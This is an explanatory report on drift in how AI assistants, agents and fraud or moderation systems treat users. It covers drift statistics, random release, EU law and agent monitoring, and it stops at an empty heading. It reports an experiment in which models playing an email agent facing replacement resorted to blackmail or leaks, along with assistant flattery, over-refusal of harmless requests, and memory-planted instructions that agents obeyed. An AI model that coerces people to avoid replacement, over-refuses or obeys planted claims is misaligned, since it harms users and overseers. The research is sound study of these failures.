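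The artificial conversations provide the best evidence of drift. They contained nothing about the student, yet they raised agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A person could get a more favorable verdict on the same quarrel just because the conversation already contained a lot of irrelevant text. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an MIT News article by Zewe, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

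Content did matter when the researchers asked for explanations of political topics. The explanations moved toward a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the conversation, which GPT 4.1 Mini did at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. The students rated how much each explanation reflected their own views on a four-point scale, and their ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher when the models inferred correctly.

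The study compared answers with and without two weeks of context but didn't measure agreement day by day, so it can't show whether agreement rose gradually, jumped early, or leveled off. The other models read the students' conversations with GPT 4.1 Mini, and they might have behaved differently after conversations of their own.

A stored profile could make such a shift last longer. A conversation's text normally stops affecting the model when the conversation ends, but a profile carries over into the next one. If the assistant updates the profile from conversations that the old profile shaped, this creates a feedback loop. For instance, an assistant might repeatedly take a user's side, record that she is "usually the reasonable one", and then rely on that note in her next quarrel. Jain and colleagues didn't study this possibility because they tested fixed profiles.

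### Serving and suspecting the same user

A model can become both more distant from a user and more agreeable, because it has no single level of trust that must go up or down. It responds to everything in the conversation, including its own replies. A friendly profile may lead it to take the user's side in a quarrel, while refusing a request makes it more cautious about the next borderline one. The studies also measured different things, so a model could both flatter a user about her marriage and refuse her questions about chemistry.

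Hryszko argues that models' tendencies to please users and to distrust them both come from training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback favors the replies that people prefer, which rewards pleasing the user. Models are also trained to refuse disguised attacks, and one collection of these, from Anthropic, contains nearly 39,000. A model trained this way may learn to distrust innocent requests that resemble disguised attacks. In Hryszko's view, the model learns to treat the user as both a source of reward and a possible threat, and cues in the conversation determine how it responds.

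This could explain why small changes in context sometimes have large effects. But a model can both help honest people and refuse attackers if it can tell them apart. The two goals conflict when requests are ambiguous, and better training examples might reduce that conflict. The argument also implies that a model switches between two responses, which need not happen gradually. In Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant Axis, which Hryszko cites, a model's position on this axis depended mainly on the latest user message and less on its earlier position. This is evidence against a slow build-up, at least for changes in the model's own persona.

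To test the argument, Hryszko ran 3,000 trials with four models. Each model played Alex, an AI assistant that manages a company's email. The emails revealed that the chief executive was having an affair and that the company planned to replace Alex with another system. Hryszko counted a response as coercive if the model used blackmail, leaked secrets, or did something similar.

The models received one of three extra paragraphs. The neutral one gave facts about the company, such as where its offices were. The trusting one told the model that it had worked with the team for 18 months and that its colleagues valued its judgment. The distrustful one mentioned doubts about AI and an upcoming performance review. With 200 trials per cell, the rates of coercive responses were:

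| Model | Neutral | Trusting | Distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The trusting paragraph more than halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of coercion. The other models rarely or never used coercion, so the experiment couldn't detect a similar effect in them. The distrustful paragraph did not significantly change Gemini's rate, although Hryszko had predicted an increase. The lack of a significant change fits the argument only if the model already distrusts people by default, which the experiment didn't measure.

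There are simpler explanations for the drop. The trusting paragraph also included the sentence "You are not being tested or evaluated", which could have changed how the model interpreted the scenario. The paragraph may also have made the planned replacement seem less threatening, or given the model a more pleasant character to play. Removing the sentence about testing would check the first explanation. Having colleagues trust Alex's human predecessor, but not Alex, could show whether friendly language alone has an effect.

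A second experiment tested whether the effect depends on letting the model reason in private notes before acting. With the notes, the trusting paragraph lowered Gemini's rate from 42% to 20%. Without them, the rate fell from 42.4% to 35%, which could be due to chance. Hryszko concludes that trust can affect the model's behavior only if the model can reason first. But with about 100 trials per condition, the difference between the two reductions could also be due to chance.

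The experiment shows that a description of a relationship can strongly affect at least one model. It doesn't show drift over time, because the 18 months of cooperation were a sentence in the instructions and each trial was a fresh start in an artificial scenario. A stored user profile may contain a similar description, but testing whether a note such as "this user has been difficult" makes an assistant treat an honest person worse would take a separate experiment.

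### When suspicion should build up

An assistant that judged each message on its own would miss some dangerous users, because requests that are harmless individually can serve a harmful purpose together. Lee notes that harmful intent may emerge only over many turns. Jordan points out that the standard collections of harmful requests label each request in isolation, so they can't be used to measure how well a model recognizes a harmful pattern across requests.

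Earlier refusals can also be useful evidence. Jordan cites tests in several languages in which attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% of the time when the model's first reply was a refusal. This doesn't prove that the first refusal caused the later ones, because models may refuse the more obvious attacks from the start. But Jordan also cites an experiment in which adding artificial refusals to the conversation made attacks succeed less often. The same effect could protect against an attacker and frustrate an honest user whom the model had refused by mistake.

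Suspicion should build up only as far as each request adds new evidence. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as honest users to send a certain kind of borderline request. After one such request, the user has about a 0.3% chance of being an attacker. If each further request is independent evidence, that chance rises to about 20% after five requests and 98% after ten.

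The requests of an honest security analyst aren't independent, because they all come from the same job. If the first request has already shown that she works on security, and people in that job routinely send such requests, the next nine add almost no evidence, and the chance that she is an attacker should stay near 0.3%. A system that treated every request as independent evidence would conclude that she was almost certainly an attacker, although her purpose had never changed. This mistake would produce gradual classification drift without any retraining, and it would be hard to spot from individual replies, since each would look like a reasonable response to another suspicious request.

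## Detecting drift in fraud and moderation systems

Banks already check their models for change, mostly by comparing this month's customers with the customers whose data they used to build the model. This check is easy to run because it doesn't require confirmed outcomes, but it can miss a large rise in the share of honest people the bank flags. To measure that rise directly, the bank must find out whether some of the people it would normally block are honest, which usually means letting a small random sample of them through.

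### The population stability index

The most widely used measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts its customers into groups, such as score bands, or just "flagged" and "not flagged". If q<sub>j</sub> is the share of customers in group j when the bank built its model, and P<sub>j</sub> is the share now, then

PSI = Σ (P<sub>j</sub> − q<sub>j</sub>) ln(P<sub>j</sub>/q<sub>j</sub>),

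where the sum covers all the groups. The index is zero if no share has changed. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, the usual rule of thumb treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial one.

If the share of customers a bank flags rises from 10% to 15%, the flagged group adds 0.05 × ln(0.15/0.10) = 0.020 to the population stability index, and the other group adds −0.05 × ln(0.85/0.90) = 0.003. The total is only 0.023, although the flagged share has grown by half. The index would not pass 0.1 until the flagged share reached about 21%.

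Gradual drift is even easier to miss. In the earlier example of a bank with 100,000 customers, the false positive rate rose from 5% to 15% over 20 months. If the bank compared each month with the first, its two-group index would pass 0.1 only in month 19. If it compared each month with the previous one, the index would never exceed 0.0005. Using ten score bands instead of two groups could raise these values by an amount that depends on which scores moved.

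The fixed limits also ignore the number of customers. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that banks use them without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real changes. With 100 customers spread evenly over ten groups, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance about a third of the time. With 100,000 customers in two groups, it would exceed 0.00004 by chance only one time in 20, so a value of 0.023 is overwhelming evidence that something has changed. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) describes the same problem and proposes an alternative whose limits depend on the sample size.

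A significance test alone has the opposite fault, because in a large enough sample it detects trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers goes from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. A standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%. They suggest measuring the size of the change instead. Four of the measures they discuss give quite different impressions of the rise from 10% to 15%:

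| Measure | Value | Suggested reading |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 0.023 | No substantial change (below 0.1) |
| Weighted effect size | 0.167 | Practically significant (above 0.1) |
| Largest relative change in any group | 50% | Depends on a limit the bank chooses |
| Overlap between old and new shares | 95% | No fixed limit |

The effect size divides each group's change by √(q<sub>j</sub>(1 − q<sub>j</sub>)) and averages the results, giving larger groups more weight. It detects this change, but like the other measures it uses only the size of each group. If a new model wrongly flags 2,475 honest customers and clears another 2,475, all four measures show no change.

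A rise in a drift index doesn't show what caused it. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, a scoring system might treat people with several recent credit checks as risky. If a new lender then checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, they all look riskier, although nobody has become less likely to repay. The index could rise just as it would if riskier customers had arrived.

### Detectors that track errors

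Another approach is to track how often the model is wrong, which avoids alarms about harmless changes in the customer base. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) lists several common detectors, including the Drift Detection Method (DDM). DDM calculates the model's error rate so far, p, and its standard error, s. It stores p and s from when their sum was lowest, and raises an alarm if the current p + s exceeds the stored p plus three times the stored s.

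DDM works well when labels are correct and immediate. The bank with 100,000 customers starts with 4,950 false positives and 400 missed frauds, an error rate of 5.35%. If its false positive rate then rises by half a percentage point a month, DDM should raise an alarm during the second month.

But the labels arrive late and contain errors. Confirming fraud often takes one to six months (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*). Blocked cases may never be confirmed. If the bank records every flagged person as a fraudster, its only recorded errors are the 400 frauds it missed, so its error rate appears to be 0.4%. Its false positive rate could triple without changing that figure.

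A feedback loop can also make a model more accurate, because people or data come to match its predictions. When Gower-Winter and colleagues simulated such loops, DDM missed all of them. ADWIN, a detector that compares older and newer data in a sliding window, found all but the weakest loops when paired with a model that caused drift. But ADWIN also responds to changes that the model didn't cause.

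Some companies use early signals in place of labels that arrive late. *Mind the Gap* describes systems at Meta that predict which customers won't pay and use customers' behavior after a transaction as a temporary label. In a live test, this led to a statistically significant increase in revenue. Such signals are risky for detecting drift if the system's own decision affects them, as when freezing an account makes a payment bounce.

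### Predicting a fraud model's mistakes

Sethi and colleagues at Mastercard tried to estimate errors before the labels arrive. Their system, PRODEM, adds a second model that predicts when the fraud model will be wrong. The fraud model has to be fast and fairly easy to interpret, but the second model can be larger and slower. It receives the same inputs and learns to reproduce the fraud model's output and to estimate the probability that the fraud model's decision is wrong.

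PRODEM estimates the false positives in a new month by counting the flagged cases whose probability of error exceeds a cutoff. It raises an alarm if this count is more than 25% above its starting level, if the ratio of false to true positives rises by more than 25%, or if the share of fraud caught, measured in money, falls by more than 25%. The published formula for the last measure includes the true labels, so it's unclear how a bank would calculate it before those labels are known.

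The researchers tested PRODEM on nine months of data from two large card issuers' portfolios. One dataset had more than 3 million card transactions a month, and the other had about 5 million active accounts. They trained a fraud model on the first two months and the second model on the third month, leaving six months for testing.

| | Transactions | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predicted errors that were real | 66% | 68% |
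| Share of real errors that PRODEM predicted | 64% | 65% |
| Actual rise in false positives, test months 1 to 6 | 201% | 173% |
| PRODEM's estimate of that rise | 170% | 144% |
| PRODEM's first alarm | Test month 4 | Test month 4 |
| First alarms from four simpler methods | Test months 5–6 | Test months 5–6 |

These results are also evidence of drift in real payment data. False positives roughly tripled even though nobody retrained the fraud model, so retraining on wrong labels can't have caused the increase. Sethi and colleagues don't give a cause. Customers may have changed their habits, and growth in the number of payments could explain part of the rise, because the figures are counts, not rates.

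The experiment was more favorable to PRODEM than real use would be. The first alarm came in the seventh month of the data, but the second model had learned from outcomes in month three. A bank that gets its labels after six months would still have been waiting for some of those outcomes. False positives had risen greatly by the end of both tests, so the experiment doesn't show how often PRODEM gives false alarms when a model is working normally. If a bank's records count wrongly blocked people as fraudsters, the second model will also learn that blocking them was correct.

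### Testing whether the system caused the change

An experiment can test whether a system's decisions are changing its data. Gower-Winter and colleagues proposed one in 2024, called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection (CB-PDD). The operator assigns labels in an artificial pattern and checks whether the data start to follow it. For a bank that wanted to test card payments, it would work roughly like this:

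1. The bank divides payments into bands by amount. It treats all payments in alternate bands as genuine and all the others as fraudulent, whatever its usual model predicts. After a set number of payments, it swaps the labels.
2. For each period between swaps, it compares the first and last payments to see how the density of cases has changed. It does this separately for cases that the pattern labeled correctly and incorrectly.
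3. After many swaps, it uses a statistical test to check whether the changes in these two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose fraudsters notice that payments of $100 to $200 always go through. Fraud in that band should grow while the bank approves those payments and shrink after the bank swaps the labels. A change in ordinary shopping habits should not reverse with each swap, so the method can distinguish performative drift from intrinsic drift. It can still give a wrong result if a large group of customers happens to move from one band to the next during a single period.

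In the simulations, CB-PDD reliably detected strong feedback loops but often missed weak ones. When there was no loop, it raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. The upper figure is surprisingly high for a statistical test set to a 1% significance level.

CB-PDD also detected the loop less often when an ordinary model decided some of the cases. In tests with a model that used a simple threshold, CB-PDD found the loop in every run when it controlled all the cases, in 58% of runs when the model decided a quarter of them, and in 4% when the model decided half. The model's own loop soon stabilized and the data stopped changing, so CB-PDD had no change to detect. A bank could therefore get a negative result from a system whose decisions had already shaped its data.

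The researchers tested CB-PDD by adding artificial feedback loops to three real datasets. It found nearly all but the weakest loops in the data on loans and drinking water. It found none in the credit card data, where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent.

A simpler experiment can test for the outcome loop, in which a decision changes the result that the operator later records. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning each case one of two predictions by coin toss and comparing the outcomes. Simply comparing flagged and unflagged people would be misleading, because the model sorts them by existing differences. With a coin toss, the two groups are similar on average, so any clear difference in outcomes should come from the predictions.

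They also estimate how many cases each group needs:

N = χ² × [2(α<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub>) − (α<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub>)²] / [2(α<sub>0</sub> − α<sub>1</sub>)²].

Here α<sub>0</sub> and α<sub>1</sub> are the rates of the outcome under the two predictions, and χ² is 3.841 for a test at the 5% level. Suppose a two-week hold on new accounts raises the share of missed first repayments from 5% to 7%. The formula gives about 1,080 accounts per group. At that size, the average result barely reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 2,200 accounts per group. If the rates were 0.5% and 0.7%, the formula would give about 11,500 per group, before any increase to raise the chance of detection.

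Effects on rare outcomes can be hard to detect, as in data from ZOZOTOWN, an online clothing store that randomly varied where recommended items appeared on the page. Gower-Winter and Krempl found that position affected clicks in the men's data, but the effect was tiny and clicks were rare. Even in samples of 100,000, the test detected the effect only 52% of the time. Fraud is rare too, and the method doesn't yet allow for late or wrong labels.

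### The ethics of arbitrary labels

For the account-hold experiment to have an 80% chance of success, the bank would have to put holds on about 2,200 randomly chosen accounts, nearly all belonging to honest people. Some of them could miss a rent payment as a result. The bank's customers haven't agreed to take part, as patients in a medical trial normally do. The bank also knows that a hold is worse for an honest customer than no hold, whereas doctors in a medical trial don't already know which treatment is better.

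The argument for the experiment is that doing nothing also harms people. The bank in the running example already flags 4,950 honest customers, and if its holds create false evidence of fraud, that number may grow. A short experiment could prevent more harm than it causes. This argument is stronger for mild measures, such as an extra text message asking a customer to confirm a payment, than for frozen accounts. A platform has even less reason to ban users at random, since it could learn much of this by having people review its existing bans.

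Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be inappropriate to use machine learning where a system's effects are subtle and the experiments needed to detect them are too expensive or unethical, unless another method can detect them. Many fraud systems would be hard to justify by this strict standard, because fraud is rare and false accusations are harmful.

### Releasing a random sample of blocked cases

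Operators can avoid most of this ethical problem by randomizing only in the lenient direction. They let through a small random share of the cases they would have blocked, then observe what happens. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a broader version called a hold-out set, which is a randomly chosen part of the population whose treatment the model does not influence.

In the running example, the bank flags 5,550 customers. If it releases a random 5% of them, or about 278 people, about 30 will be fraudsters and 248 will be honest. From this sample the bank can estimate its precision at about 10.8%, give or take 4 percentage points.

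The bank can estimate the false positive rate much more accurately. Each released person represents 20 flagged people, so the 248 honest ones represent about 4,960, or 5% of all honest customers. The margin of error is only about 0.2 percentage points, because the bank knows exactly how many people it flagged and only has to estimate from the sample how many of them were honest. This is accurate enough to detect a rise of half a percentage point in a month.

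The sample also helps explain a rise in flags. Suppose the bank flags 6,045 people the next month, 495 more than before. A 5% sample will contain about 30 fraudsters if the additional people are all honest and about 55 if they are all fraudsters, but the stability index would be the same in both cases.

At least two payment companies have used this method. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes how Stripe let through some payments that its fraud model would have blocked. Adyen, which calls its version "control traffic", randomly selects a very small percentage of all transactions and completes them whatever their risk score, so that its clients can see which of their rules would have blocked good customers.

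Stripe let through a larger share of the risky payments just above the threshold, where the model was least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores. To correct for this, the analyst gives each released payment a weight of 1 divided by its chance of release. A payment with a 20% chance counts as five payments, and one with a 1% chance counts as 100. The weighted total estimates what would have happened if Stripe had blocked nothing.

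The company can use the same weights to train its next model. Without released payments, that model's training data would include little of the fraud the previous model caught. Manapat explained in the abstract of an earlier talk, in 2015, that this biases the new model toward the kinds of fraud the old one missed. The released payments also let the company test any number of new models or thresholds on past data before using them.

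Manapat warns of two mistakes. The first is to treat linked payments as independent. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten more times, so the company should release or block the whole session. If it decided on each attempt separately, a persistent fraudster would have a good chance of eventually getting through. The second is to make some releases too rare. A released payment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of release gets a weight of 10,000. Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day measurement period.

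With random release, the bank in the example knowingly lets about 30 fraudsters through, and their victims may be other customers. Some cases, such as accounts suspected of child exploitation, are too dangerous to release, so a platform would have to recheck a random sample of them by hand. Random release provides labels that would otherwise never exist, but the bank still has to wait for the outcomes of the people it releases.

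### Scoring the same cases with every version

A bank could check each update as researchers checked Perspective, by running the old and new versions on the same fixed set of past cases. Any difference in the results must come from the model, the rules or the threshold.

A fixed set of records can reveal quite small changes. Suppose a bank keeps the records of 10,000 customers it knows to be honest. The old model flags 500 of them. The new model flags 60 more and clears 10 of the original 500, for a total of 550. The false positive rate has risen from 5% to 5.5%, and a split as uneven as 60 to 10 would almost never happen by chance. The bank should report the number of new flags and the number cleared, because the total alone can hide flags that moved from one person to another.

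If the set of cases includes only customers whom the bank accepted, it leaves out the honest people whom the bank wrongly refused, so it should include some cases from the random releases. The bank shouldn't train the model on any of these cases, or the model may do better on them than on other people. The bank should also add recent cases in a separate set, because customers from five years ago may not resemble today's.

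A fixed test set of saved accounts can't reveal every kind of drift. An account saved with one strike will still have one strike in every later test, even though the real account may have collected three more because the first made moderators suspicious. To detect this loop, the platform would have to follow real accounts over time.

### Error rates by group

A system's overall error rate can stay stable while errors rise for a minority. Suppose 9,900 of the bank's 99,000 honest customers regularly send money abroad. At first the bank wrongly flags 8% of them and 4.7% of everyone else. A year later it wrongly flags 16% of them and 3.8% of everyone else. The overall rate is 5% both times, even though the rate for honest customers who send money abroad has doubled.

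The bank should therefore calculate the false positive rate separately for each group, both on its fixed set and among the people it releases. It needs true outcomes, since legitimate customers mislabeled as fraudulent would not be counted as false positives. At first the bank wrongly flags 792 customers who send money abroad, and a 5% release would include only about 40 of them. To get a larger sample from a small group like this, it could combine several months of data or release a larger share of the group and weight the results accordingly.

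This is fairly easy for age, but many banks don't record their customers' ethnicity. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that scoring models usually can't use race or gender because of the risk of bias. Leaving them out doesn't prevent bias and can make it harder to measure.

### Finding the cause of a changed label

No single method can identify every cause, so an operator needs to combine them:

| Method | What it can identify | What it can't distinguish or may miss |
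|---|---|---|
| Stability index | A change in the makeup of customers or scores | Whether the system caused it, and whether errors increased |
| Error-based detector | A rise in recorded errors | The cause, and errors that nobody records |
| PRODEM | A probable rise in errors before labels arrive | The cause |
| CB-PDD | A change in the data caused by the system's labels | Weak or stable loops, and loops involving rare outcomes |
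| Random release | The true error rate among people the system would block | The cause of a change in that rate |
| Fixed reference cases | A change in the model, rules or threshold | Changes in the population or in people's records |
| Error rates by group | Which people the change affects | The cause |

Suppose random releases show that the false positive rate has risen from 5% to 7%. The bank can score its fixed set with last year's model and threshold, then with this year's. If the rate rises there too, the system itself has become harsher. The bank can then run the new model with the old threshold, adjusted if the two models use different scales, to help show whether the model or the threshold is responsible.

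If the model is responsible, the bank can train a second version on the same period, using only outcomes that don't depend on its own flags. If this version has a lower false positive rate on the fixed set, the bank's labels probably caused the drift. If neither version is harsher on the fixed set, the customers or their records must have changed. A hold-out set could then show whether the bank's decisions caused that change, because people the model never affected would show much less of it.

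A change in one customer's label is harder to explain. The bank can rescore her old and new records with both versions of the model to find out whether her data or the model caused the change. But someone still has to judge whether a change in her data, such as a move abroad, is relevant.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the three main European laws here that mentions feedback loops directly. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after they come into use, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". It's less clear whether this covers a model that stays fixed between monthly retrainings. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, and Article 26 requires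 the organizations that use them to monitor them too.

But these duties don't cover most of the systems in this section. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but explicitly exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and ordinary content moderation isn't on the list. The list does include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so a model like the Dutch one would probably count as high-risk.

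The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the duties covering these uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest. The original text covers systems in use before the start date only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Freezing someone's account would probably qualify. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble mentions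 fraud monitoring as something a law could authorize, so fraud detection isn't automatically exempt.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rules broadly. In December 2023 it ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result. The court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the outcome. Such an explanation wouldn't help much if the customer's data haven't changed since last year but the bank has lowered its threshold.

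The Digital Services Act has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must normally tell the user why, and whether it used automated tools. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't fully automate them. Small companies are generally exempt from the complaint rules, but not from the duty to give reasons.

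Article 15 of the same law also requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate at least once a year, or every six months for the largest platforms. A series of these reports could reveal gradual drift if a platform measured errors the same way each time, using a random sample of its decisions. The law doesn't require that method, and an error rate based only on successful appeals would leave out everyone who didn't appeal.

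## Monitoring how agents assign roles to people

An AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system, is harder to monitor than a fraud score. It may never record what role it has assigned to a person, so its operator may have to infer the role from its actions. Researchers have tested parts of four methods that could help, but apparently nobody has used any of them to track drift in how a deployed agent assigns roles to people.

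### The roles to track

Suppose an agent runs the inbox of a small online shop. It answers customers, books couriers, and pays suppliers when the owner, Maria, tells it to. Its role assignment is its working judgement of what each person is to it. The operator needs to track at least four roles:

| Role | In the shop | What a mistake could look like |
|---|---|---|
| A person whose instructions count | Maria | The agent refuses her routine payments, or obeys a supplier as if he were Maria |
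| Customer | Someone who wants a refund | The agent demands proof of identity that it didn't need a month ago |
| Third party | A neighbor who accepts a parcel | The agent gives the neighbor's phone number to a customer |
| Suspected attacker | Someone posing as Maria | The agent puts an honest customer in this role, or no longer notices impostors |

Researchers call the person in the first row a principal. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work together, defines a principal as a person, team or organization that an agent acts for and is accountable to. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly studied agents that deal only with the user they serve. An agent that phones a restaurant for its user also talks to someone it doesn't serve. If, without suspecting anyone, it gradually came to give the restaurant's wishes more weight than its user's,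 its role assignments would be drifting.

Some agents may not assign people stable roles to begin with. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) each had a designated owner but constantly dealt with other people and agents, and they had no explicit model of whom they served or what they owed everyone else. An operator therefore has to measure how much an agent's treatment of the same person varies between runs before calling a change drift.

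Unlike a fixed fraud model, an agent can also treat the same request differently because of earlier parts of the conversation, a note it saved weeks ago, or an update from the model's supplier.

### Repeating the same harmless requests

The operator can write a set of harmless requests and send them to a test copy of the agent, first in a fresh conversation and then after different conversation histories. One history might be a long chat about shipping times, and another might be a customer's legitimate questions about card fraud. The operator resets the copy after every request so that one answer can't affect the next. The operator can then count refusals, demands for identification, warnings, and cases the agent passes to a human.

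Suppose the agent refuses 8 of 200 requests in a fresh conversation (4%) and 18 of 200 after a long neutral one (9%). The difference is 5 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.04 × 0.96/200 + 0.09 × 0.91/200) = 0.0245.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 4.8 points, so the true rise could be from 0.2 to 9.8 points. An exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about a 7% chance of a gap at least this large if the history made no difference, so the evidence is borderline.

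If both conditions use the same 200 requests, the operator can get more out of the data by comparing them request by request. All three rows below are consistent with totals of 8 and 18:

| Refused only after the long conversation | Refused only in the fresh one | Chance of a split at least this uneven if history made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 12 | 2 | 1.3% |
| 18 | 8 | 7.6% |

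With 1,000 requests in each condition and the same rates, the margin in the simple comparison would shrink to 2.1 points. Sending 20 requests 50 times each would be less reliable, because the result might depend on something unusual about those 20. An operator that tests 20 histories a week at the 5% significance level can expect about one false alarm a week, so it should repeat any surprising result with new requests before acting on it.

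The experiments on earlier refusals and stored profiles used much the same design, so researchers know it can detect changes in treatment. Running the test every week on a deployed agent is still only a proposal. The test's main weakness is that a refusal doesn't show which role the agent has assigned to someone. The agent may refuse because it is staying consistent with an earlier answer, or it may recognize the test and behave differently. The invented histories may also differ from those of real customers.

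Harmless requests can reveal growing suspicion but not growing trust. To detect growing trust, the operator needs to send requests from a customer's account that only Maria may make, such as a change to a supplier's bank details. These tests should run on a copy of the agent with no access to real money, and the agent should decline every request, whatever the history.

### Reading probes at every turn

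An operator with access to the model's activations can also run a linear probe after each message and watch for a trend. In principle, this could reveal a change before it affects the agent's behavior, provided the probe measures the role the model assigns to a person.

Some probes detect which source a model attributes a text to, such as the user or a web page. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used them to show that models attribute a text to a source more by its style than by its label. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tried a similar probe on two models as a detector of planted instructions. In exploratory results, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a perfect probe of this kind would show only that the model attributes a text to the user, not whether it classifies that user as a customer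 or an attacker.

Other probes detect harmful requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether such a probe still works after a model update. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four base models, then applied it unchanged to the developer's chat version of that model and to a reasoning version trained on a stronger model's answers. The direction in the activations that separates safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes worked about as well as before, with AUC changes between −0.015 and +0.053 across two sets of prompts.

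The probes were much worse at telling real harm from alarming words. On prompts from a separate collection, at the probes' default threshold, they flagged:

| Kind of prompt | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 59–81% |
| Harmless but alarming | 29–42% |
| Ordinary | 0–3% |

At a rate of 35%, an honest security analyst who sends 20 alarming but harmless requests would set off about seven alarms, even if the model's classification of her never changed.

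Updating a model can also make a probe's alarm threshold unreliable. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts. An operator who kept the old threshold could therefore see a jump in alarms after an update and mistake it for growing suspicion, when only the scale of the probe's scores had changed. Tsatsos also found that a threshold set to catch 90% of harmful prompts in one collection caught only 19% to 34% in the other. The operator has to reset the threshold on a fixed set of prompts after each update.

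To separate a change in the model's view of a user from a change of topic, an operator could copy the conversation after every tenth message, add the same neutral question to each copy, and read the probe there, so that the latest message is always identical. The operator would also need control conversations of the same length, because a probe trained on short texts may become less accurate as the text grows. Both this method and the use of a probe for hostile users to detect drift, based on a representation like the one Holmov and colleagues found, are still proposals.

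### Recording roles and their sources

The software around the model can write down what the agent has learned about people and where each statement came from. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, built a system that does this for an agent's memory. It gives each stored claim three labels. The kind is what the claim would do if the agent adopted it, on a scale that runs from description through attribute, preference and rule to permission. The authority is the strongest kind that the claim's source is entitled to establish, and the scope is the person it applies to. Authority depends on the channel:

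| Channel | Strongest kind it can establish |
|---|---|
| The principal's own message | Permission |
| Another person in a conversation | An attribute of that person |
| A web page, email, document or tool output | A description of what the source says |

The agent ranks each claim by its kind and by the authority of the channel it arrived through, then treats it according to the lower of the two. Suppose a supplier emails the shop that Maria has approved automatic payments. The claim is a permission, but because it arrived by email, the agent treats it as a description. The agent can use it to tell Maria what the supplier wrote, but not to pay him. The software itself records the channel, so a supplier can't gain authority by writing in Maria's style.

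In tests with planted claims, withholding untrusted claims reduced how often the agent endorsed or acted on a planted claim, from 26.7% to 2.6% of cases for GPT-5.6-terra and from 49.8% to 6.2% for GPT-4o-mini. The agents also got better at recalling what users had asked them to remember. When Li and colleagues instead left the untrusted claims in view with a warning label, the rates were 6.2% for GPT-5.6-terra and 19.6% for GPT-4o-mini. A label therefore protects less than withholding if the model is free to ignore it.

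SAFE-Mem was less effective against ordinary mistakes about people. In tests where a document only suggested something about the user, GPT-5.6-terra avoided stating it as fact in 48% of cases with SAFE-Mem, up from 35% without it.

SAFE-Mem also limits one possible feedback loop, in which an agent turns a claim into an established fact by storing and rereading it. When the agent writes to memory, the new claim gets the lowest authority of anything the agent had in view while writing it. If a rival's email calls a customer a fraudster and the shop's agent summarizes that email, the summary remains a description, not an established fact.

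Extending this from statements to people's roles is a proposal. The shop's log might record that a customer became a suspected attacker on May 14 because the payment system reported two failed card payments, along with the version of the model that was running. The operator could then count how many customers were given that role each month and have someone check a random sample, as a bank does with its flags.

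A written role can differ from the one the agent acts on. The log might record a user as a customer while the agent treats them as a thief. The operator can test this by sending the fixed requests from accounts with different recorded roles and checking that the agent's treatment matches each role. The labels can also be wrong. On one judgement, whether a user had asked the system to remember something, the system's answers matched Li and colleagues' own labels in only 84% of cases. The channel also identifies an account rather than the person typing, so a thief who took over Maria's account would have all her authority.

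### Reading the agent's reasoning

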